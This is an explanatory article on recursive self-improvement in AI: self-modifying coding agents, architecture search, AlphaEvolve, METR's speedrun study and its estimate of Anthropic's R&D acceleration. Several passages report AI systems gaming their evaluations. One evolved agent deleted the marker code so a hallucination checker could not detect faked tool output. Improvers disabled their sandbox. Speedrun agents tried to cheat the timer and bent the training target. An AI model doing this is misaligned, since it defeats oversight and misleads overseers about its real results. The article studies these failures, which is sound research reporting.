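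1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent failing at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

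The system favours parents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score *α* and *n* working children, the weight is 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent with four children that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.1. One with no children that solves 40% has a weight of about 0.27, so the system picks it more often. This allows for changes that improve scores only later. In the lineage of the best agent on one benchmark, two agents scored lower than their parents.

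That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that people have confirmed are solvable. The score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were fairly ordinary. The first agent could view or replace only whole files, while later ones could view particular lines and replace part of the text. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best one.

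Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, so they differ slightly from those for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
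| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit could spoil everything that came after it. The version in which the starting agent made every edit shows how much self-improvement contributed. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Trial and error with an editor that never improved was therefore enough to produce nearly two-thirds of the gain, and letting improved agents do the editing added the remaining 11 points.

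Even that comparison is not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. The results don't show what the simpler versions would have achieved with the same budget.

The improved scaffolds also helped some other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench scaffold raised the score from 19% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot scaffold, which the system developed with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the test tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is weak evidence.

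### Agents that cheated on the test

Selecting agents by score favours anything that raises the score, including cheating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running the command. In a separate experiment of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would not do this. The code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A hidden checker looked for the same markers in the model's own text, because finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool.

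One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another needed only two modifications to get a perfect score, but it did so by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The checker then had nothing to detect, but the false results remained. The agents cheated more often when they could see the checker's code.

The Self-Taught Optimizer had similar problems. In one case, an improver returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape and was scored as more than 1,000% accurate. When Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements, 0.42% of them disabled the sandbox, which limits what a program can do. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

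*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) analyzes the same failure mathematically and shows how the true score can fall when the measurable substitute differs from the intended objective, even if the system's goals never change. Requiring proof would not have helped, because a Gödel machine rewarded by the checker could have proved that deleting the markers was an improvement.

The main SWE-bench result seems more trustworthy, though o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues checked the modifications and found no sign of hard-coded answers. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its development, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

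### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's score did not reliably predict how well its descendants would do. Their system therefore judges an agent by the combined success rate of the agent and its descendants. Suppose an agent solves 5 of 10 tasks and its three children solve 3 of 10 each, so the family solves 14 of 40, or 35%. Another agent solves only 4 of 10, but its three children solve 6 of 10 each, which gives 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually continue with the second family, even though the first agent scored higher than the second.

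With GPT-5-mini, its best agent solved 56.67% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Two earlier methods reached 50% and 53.33%, the latter only two tasks behind. It had a clearer advantage in computing time, which it cut by a factor of 2.38. Wang and colleagues also proved that a perfect version of their family measure would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that proofs use no resources and that tests can be repeated without affecting one another, whereas Schmidhuber's original machine had a single lifetime and had to use part of it searching for proofs.

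*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the self-improvement loop editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed, handwritten instructions to decide what an agent should improve, and these suited only coding. A hyperagent contains both the code that does a task and the code that proposes changes, and it can edit both. Some hyperagents built a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked without being told to.

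This brought no clear benefit on Polyglot, where the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the older system had gained. The benefit appeared on a new task, building programs to grade mathematics solutions. The researchers gave this task to hyperagents that had developed on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for simulated robots. After 50 rounds, the programs these hyperagents built had a median score of 0.63, while those built by the original hyperagent scored 0. Transferring only the code that proposes changes worked almost as well, at 0.62.

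This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving things in general. The original hyperagent's score of zero exaggerates the difference, though, because its grader failed to give answers in the required format. In a longer test, where both versions could keep improving themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference. The earlier experience sped up progress but may not have raised the level at which it stopped. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

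Other groups have changed different parts of the procedure. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The same paper reports a newer result of 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench set. The system that achieved this score used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the higher score does not show that its method of self-improvement was better.

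| System | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Model and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Models, instructions for choosing improvements, parent selection and tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Model, search rules and tests |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | The scaffold and the code that proposes changes | Model, parent selection and tests |

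### Why a fixed model limits the gain

None of these four systems changed the weights of its language model. A better scaffold can make a large difference when the first one is poor, as it was in most of these experiments, but the model still has to produce the ideas.

A scaffold can turn a model's occasional success on a problem into reliable success, but it helps little when the model almost never succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the scaffold can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts will solve the problem 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 20 attempts will work about 0.2% of the time, and it would take almost 7,000 to reach even odds. Extra attempts help much less if the scaffold cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

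The model that runs in the scaffold usually writes the edits to it too, so the model's weaknesses limit the search for a better scaffold. Once the model has removed the obvious waste, further gains require ideas that it may not have. In the Hyperagents experiments, a grader designed by people improved only from 0.67 to 0.70 after 200 rounds.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) derives a more abstract limit. It treats the model, the code repositories and the test feedback as fixed resources. One unchanging program with the same resources could simulate the whole process of self-modification, so self-modification cannot solve any kind of problem that no unchanging program with those resources could solve. This limit concerns only what is possible in principle, so self-modification might still find a good program much sooner than human engineers would.

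A scaffold can also extend the model's abilities by calling other software. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that forgets earlier work can use a database. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that better models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding tests, but they expect tools and external memory to remain essential for harder work. They also point out that an agent able to rewrite any code could rewrite a training script and produce a new model, which would remove the limit. They did not try this because of the compute it would take.

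## AI systems that design neural networks and training methods

An agent that edits its scaffold still runs on the same network. Researchers have also built systems that design networks or improve the code that trains them. These systems come closest to what people usually mean by an AI rewiring itself, although in most cases they redesign another network rather than their own.

### Neural architecture search

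In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. The designing network, called the controller, was small, with two layers of 35 units. It described each new network as a list of choices. For each layer of an image-recognition network, it chose the number of filters (grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to patterns), their size and, in some runs, how far they moved at each step.

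A computer then built the network, trained it on 45,000 small pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The training procedure calculated a reward, *R*, from that accuracy and compared it with *b*, a moving average over earlier networks. It then adjusted the controller's weights by an amount that depended on *R* − *b*, making the same choices more likely next time if the network had beaten the average and less likely if it had done worse.

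The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Its best design got 4.47% of the test pictures wrong. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, so the search's design was more accurate only after the manual change. Another human design, which used a technique that the search did not, had an error of 3.46%.

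The results were more impressive on text, where the controller designed a small component that a network applies to each word in turn. It could choose from about 6 × 10¹⁶ such components and tried at most 15,000. The best one lowered the record perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, from 66.0 to 62.4.

The controller got better at choosing as the search went on, but it never redesigned itself. The networks it produced could recognise pictures or predict words but could not design networks, so any benefit to the next round of research had to come through people.

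### Random search did nearly as well

Replacing the controller with random choices shows how much it contributed. When Zoph and Le did this, their controller performed much better than random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, improved random search by abandoning unpromising networks early in training, which left compute for trying more designs. On the same image dataset, random search reached an error of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% reported for ENAS, a leading search method at the time. Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

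Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers that introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018. None provided everything another group would need to reproduce its results exactly.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight methods of neural architecture search (NAS) on five image datasets. Most performed about equally well, and the designs they found were rarely much better than an average design from the set they searched. Most of the recent gains in accuracy seemed to come from improvements people made to the training procedure.

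Random search did well partly because people had already excluded most of the bad designs. A hundred random picks will, on average, include one from the top 1%, and in a carefully prepared set the top 1% is very good. As the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains, random search does much worse when the set is large and nobody has narrowed it down.

Even when the set of possible designs is limited, a better search method can improve on random search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested random search on a standard collection of designs whose accuracy researchers already knew. After 2,000 tries, random search found networks with an average accuracy of 93.66%, while the best network in the collection had 94.18%. A better method could have gained about half a percentage point, which is worthwhile, but the people who chose the set of designs to search had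 already done much of the design work.

### AlphaEvolve

A language model does not need a fixed list of choices, because it can write new code and draw on what it has read about programming. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that uses the company's Gemini models in this way. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer begins by supplying instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any other version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

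1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions and puts it in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose edits. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes these as blocks of text to search for and replace.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program.
4. The evaluator scores the result.
5. The database keeps the programs that score well, along with some that work differently, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

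*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The procedure resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but AlphaEvolve evolves programs to solve a particular problem rather than rewriting itself.

Google has applied AlphaEvolve to running and training AI. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a result from Google's data centres, where a system named Borg decides which machine should run each job. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for rating the machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

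The other result was a faster kernel for multiplying matrices during the training of Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This one splits each large matrix into smaller tiles, and the best way to split it depends on the chip. AlphaEvolve wasn't told how the chip worked, but by timing different versions it found a way of choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average.

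Making a kernel 23% faster speeds up training by less than 23%, because the kernel takes up only part of the training time. If it took up 5%, for example, the whole run would be about 0.9% shorter. But even a small saving is useful at Google's scale, and here an AI model helped to train its successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms from the system were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

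Kernels suit this method because a computer can quickly time them and check that their answers are still correct, but there is limited room to speed them up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% of the greatest possible efficiency can only become twice as fast. They expect AI to help some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt", a period of rapid progress that ends when the parts AI cannot improve account for most of the cost. They also expect new architectures to benefit less than kernels because testing an architecture costs far more.

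### Automatic searches for a better architecture

Nearly all leading language models are based on the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its main operation, attention, compares each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the summary may lose details the network needs later.

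*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to search for better forms of linear attention. Language models proposed designs, ran experiments, analysed the results and used them to choose what to try next. Xu and colleagues claimed to have discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures after 1,773 experiments.

That sounds more impressive than it was. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same two numbers, says the 105 designs beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention. Beating one baseline in a specialised area is a low standard for "state of the art", and only five of the designs were then tested at large scale. Xu and colleagues also report that their best design improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, another human design, though that may still be a small improvement.

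About 6% of the experiments produced a design that beat DeltaNet, but this figure is also hard to interpret. A network's score varies slightly between training runs, so a few designs that are no better than DeltaNet would probably beat it by luck. A comparison with random changes to DeltaNet, given the same compute, would show how much the system's reasoning contributed. That reasoning also had a lot of human work to build on, since the system in *ASI-Evolve* started with about 150 notes taken from 100 papers on efficient architectures.

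A search from October 2026 needed far fewer attempts. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of AI agents evaluated 63 candidates and chose one called Context-First DeltaNet. The agents started from a network that stores its running summary as a matrix, which supplies different information depending on the network's query. The new design adds a vector that supplies the same information for every query. For each new word, the network updates the vector first, then stores in the matrix only what the vector did not predict.

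The agents had picked the best of 63 candidates, so its score in the search was probably partly luck. The researchers therefore retrained it at a larger size, about 1.3 billion weights, alongside three human designs with the same training budget. They report that it was still effective. This is better evidence than a count of winners, because luck in the first test would not carry over to the second. Even the larger model is small compared with the leading ones, and improvements found in small models do not always hold in large ones.

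There is no public sign that an automatically discovered architecture has replaced the transformer at the frontier. Companies keep many details of their best models secret, so one could be in use without outsiders knowing. But some developers publish their designs, and successful ideas spread visibly among them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the example of Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training. People invented it in October 2024 while working on a small language model, and developers have since used it for much larger ones, including the trillion-weight Kimi K2. No design from an automatic search is publicly known to have had comparable success.

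### Making training code faster

Current models do much better when the task is to speed up existing training code. Anthropic reports that the speed-up its models achieved on a training program rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

That is a large improvement in less than a year, but the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Well-known methods can greatly speed up a program that wastes most of its time, while even a 1% gain can be hard to find in code that experts have spent years improving.

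The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is a harder test. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Shetty report that four of the recent records were credited to AI agents. They describe the AI contributions as fairly shallow. One replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls and cut training time by about 1.2%, whereas Muon, a human-designed optimiser, had cut it by 21%.

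In July, METR (2026) published a study of how much agents could achieve on the speedrun without human help. It introduced the **expenditure horizon**, the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. The cost had stayed stable since early 2025, although the easy improvements at the start of the competition had cost only about $200 per 1%.

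METR then gave six models the code from record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds, and access to 32 GPUs. Each run could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran each agent's solution more than 40 times. In these reruns, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR considers equivalent to one or two human contributions.

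The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row may underestimate the agents. METR's estimate of human effort, about 1,650 hours for all contestants over two years, leaves out about 500 hours that one contestant reported spending on general thinking and discussion over the year. Including such time would make human progress noticeably more expensive. The agents' set-up was also wasteful, with experiments accounting for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't make them much larger.

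The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and said about 70% of the ideas would be acceptable. Those ideas accounted for only 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the model found by studying its own timing records. But much of the work was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, most of them combinations of a few settings.

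Some changes exploited the exact target. Opus 4.8, for instance, made the program keep training past its planned end until it barely reached the target, and the maintainer rejected this change as brittle. In earlier trials, agents had tried to cheat more directly, and METR had moved the timer and the final test into files the agents could not edit.

Memorization can also inflate such results. When METR started some runs from a much older record, models applied later human improvements that were probably in their training data. In the main study, no model showed knowledge of the records after number 78.

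Agents have found larger gains elsewhere. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his own code for training a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said that he had not found these improvements himself, but that they were not groundbreaking research. The speedrun already had 38 contributors, which probably explains part of the difference from METR's result.

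### The apple-picking model

An agent that finds a 1% improvement for a few thousand dollars may not find a hundred such improvements if a company runs it a hundred times. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples with a short robot. The robot is cheap and quickly picks everything on the lower branches, so a second robot of the same height has almost nothing left to pick.

Let *λ* be the share of apples that the robot can reach. People can reach all of them. If *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which they find apples, then:

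apples remaining = *λe*^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>)

The first term represents the easier improvements, which both people and AI agents are finding. The second represents the harder ones, which only people can find, so spending more on agents does not change it.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the possible improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money. With *r*<sub>H</sub> = 0.1 and *r*<sub>A</sub> = 1, the shares of all improvements found are:

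| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 26% | 27% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% | 40% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% | 67% |

The agents are ahead at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about 3.4, called the expenditure horizon. The best strategy is to spend the first 1.35 on agents and the rest on people. Each new generation of agents then gives research a one-time boost, after which progress returns to its earlier pace. In more common models of AI research, better AI makes researchers permanently more productive or replaces them altogether.

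METR's results fit the general pattern. Newer AI models kept finding improvements as their budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, but each further gain of the same size cost about twice as much as the one before. This is a severe slowdown, though not quite the fixed ceiling in the model. The model also leaves out people and agents working together, and the new easy improvements that a human discovery can create for agents to find. Muon, for example, came with settings that then needed tuning.

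Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how difficult an improvement AI agents can make. They give two estimates of how much expert work agents in March 2026 could contribute to a well-studied problem, one of about a week and the other of about a month. At METR's rate of 16 hours for each 1% improvement, the gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the speedrun are worth only two or three working days. Other problems may offer more easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that there are many in prompts and scaffolds, where tests take few resources, and fewer in the main stage of training, where it may take a long time to learn whether an idea works at scale.

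In a second version of the model, the robot grows by eating the apples it picks. Here *f* is the density of apples at the robot's current height, and *β* is the height it gains from each apple. Without human help, progress sustains itself only if *fβ* is greater than 1, just as the reaction in Fermi's reactor kept growing only because *k* was above 1. If *fβ* is 1.2, for example, each extra centimetre of reach provides enough apples for the next robot to gain another 1.2 centimetres.

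The number of possible improvements can vary with difficulty, so a self-improving system could advance quickly for several generations and then reach a level where few new improvements are within its reach. It could also stay stuck until people found enough of the harder improvements to get it past a gap. METR's study measured how many improvements agents could find in one small area, but not how much more capable those improvements would make the next generation.

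## How much AI now speeds up AI development

METR's speedrun study tested agents on one small program. A company that trains frontier models also has to choose research directions, collect data, run large experiments and decide which results to believe, so speeding up one program may not change its overall pace much. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate for a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

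### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with data on the company's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

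Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR mostly analysed figures that Anthropic had collected, with help from two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring how much AI speeds up AI development.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and describe what was removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

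Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

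METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Faster progress on benchmarks

The most important evidence METR could publish is a trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which it can also calculate for unreleased models.

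METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the faster rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two.

The result depends a good deal on how the analyst does the calculation:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
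| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

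Including newer, unreleased models also raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 times acceleration that Anthropic had reported earlier in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October.

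These models help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after. Such a jump could mean that Anthropic had trained a much larger model than usual. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, Todd thought this was one of the likelier explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future gains forward this way, but it cannot keep making models five times larger at short intervals.

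According to thezvi, the scores no longer fit a single jump once the three later models are included. This makes a single jump less likely, but the three models cover only about four months, which is a short period for judging whether a long-term trend has changed.

METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also exaggerate the acceleration. In the example above, if the normal rate were 12 points a year and Anthropic had managed only 10, then 19 points a year would be about 1.6 times normal.

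The AECI also favours tasks with answers that a computer or a language model can grade. Much of AI research has no such answers. When a researcher decides to spend three months on one idea and drop another, for example, no automatic grader can judge that decision until long afterwards. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure about messier ones.

The error could also go the other way. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so the tests cannot register much further improvement. METR's tests of public models face a similar difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,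 2026) reports that the skills that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Why METR credits AI

Steady growth in training compute cannot explain an acceleration, although models trained with more compute usually perform better. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and its models gain 10 points a year. Those 10 points already include the effect of the tripling. To gain 19 points a year through compute alone, the company would have to increase its compute much more than threefold each year.

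METR looked at Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal to compensate.

The evidence that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration is weaker than the evidence against training compute. The published evidence comes largely from interviews and surveys, which METR found consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team also had some internal disagreements.

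The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to these models. A new method can speed up progress even if people invented it without help from AI.

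Research compute is another possible cause, and it is separate from the compute that trains a company's final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast, but doubling labour alone makes it only about 1.46 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the same computers.

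Tadepalli argues that when AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, their company has a strong incentive to increase their compute in the same proportion. He calculates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The formula roughly explains this result, because if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

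METR's confident finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because experiments use so much of a laboratory's compute. The size of the correction depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which cannot be inferred from its incentive to add some. Arguably, AI also deserves part of the credit for the extra compute if it made the compute worth buying. But separating AI's contribution from that of compute still matters for whether the acceleration could sustain itself, because a company can copy an AI researcher for free but has to pay for every chip.

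### Why a 12-fold gain does not make a company 12 times as fast

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls, staff who used its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because one person's gain is different from the whole company's.

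Suppose a research project takes 12 weeks: six for writing code and analysing results, two for discussions and decisions, and four for waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, those six weeks become half a week, and the project takes 6.5 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast overall. If AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take six weeks.

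The effect on the company's models is smaller still, because some of their improvement comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not directly affect. If research and larger training runs each used to provide half of the company's progress, making research 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast.

The table shows what happens when AI speeds up different shares of the project 12-fold. The last column is still based on the assumption that research provided half of the earlier progress.

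| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Speed of the project | Pace of the company's progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 100% | 12 times | 6.5 times |

So a true 12-fold gain on 70% of the work would be enough to produce METR's 1.9. These shares are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones. But the example shows that the employees' figure and METR's could both be right.

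The example also assumes that people keep working as they did before, but when code takes less work to write, they write more of it. They might test five versions of an idea instead of one, or build a tool that would once have taken too long. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the value of this extra code from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged (added to the company's shared programs) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024.

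If a new line of code is as good as an old one, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A discussion of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong helps explain why. Suppose each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and the two used to take equal shares of a researcher's time. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either coding used to take far more than half of researchers' time or they now use code in place of other work.

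A third possibility is that much of the new code is worth less than the old. One participant in the discussion wrote that because code had become easier to produce, their team could test more product ideas, but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Other surveys also suggest that people gain more speed than value. When METR (2026) asked people about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. For instance, someone might use AI to finish a minor task in a third of the time, but might have skipped that task without AI. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

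People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues at METR in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

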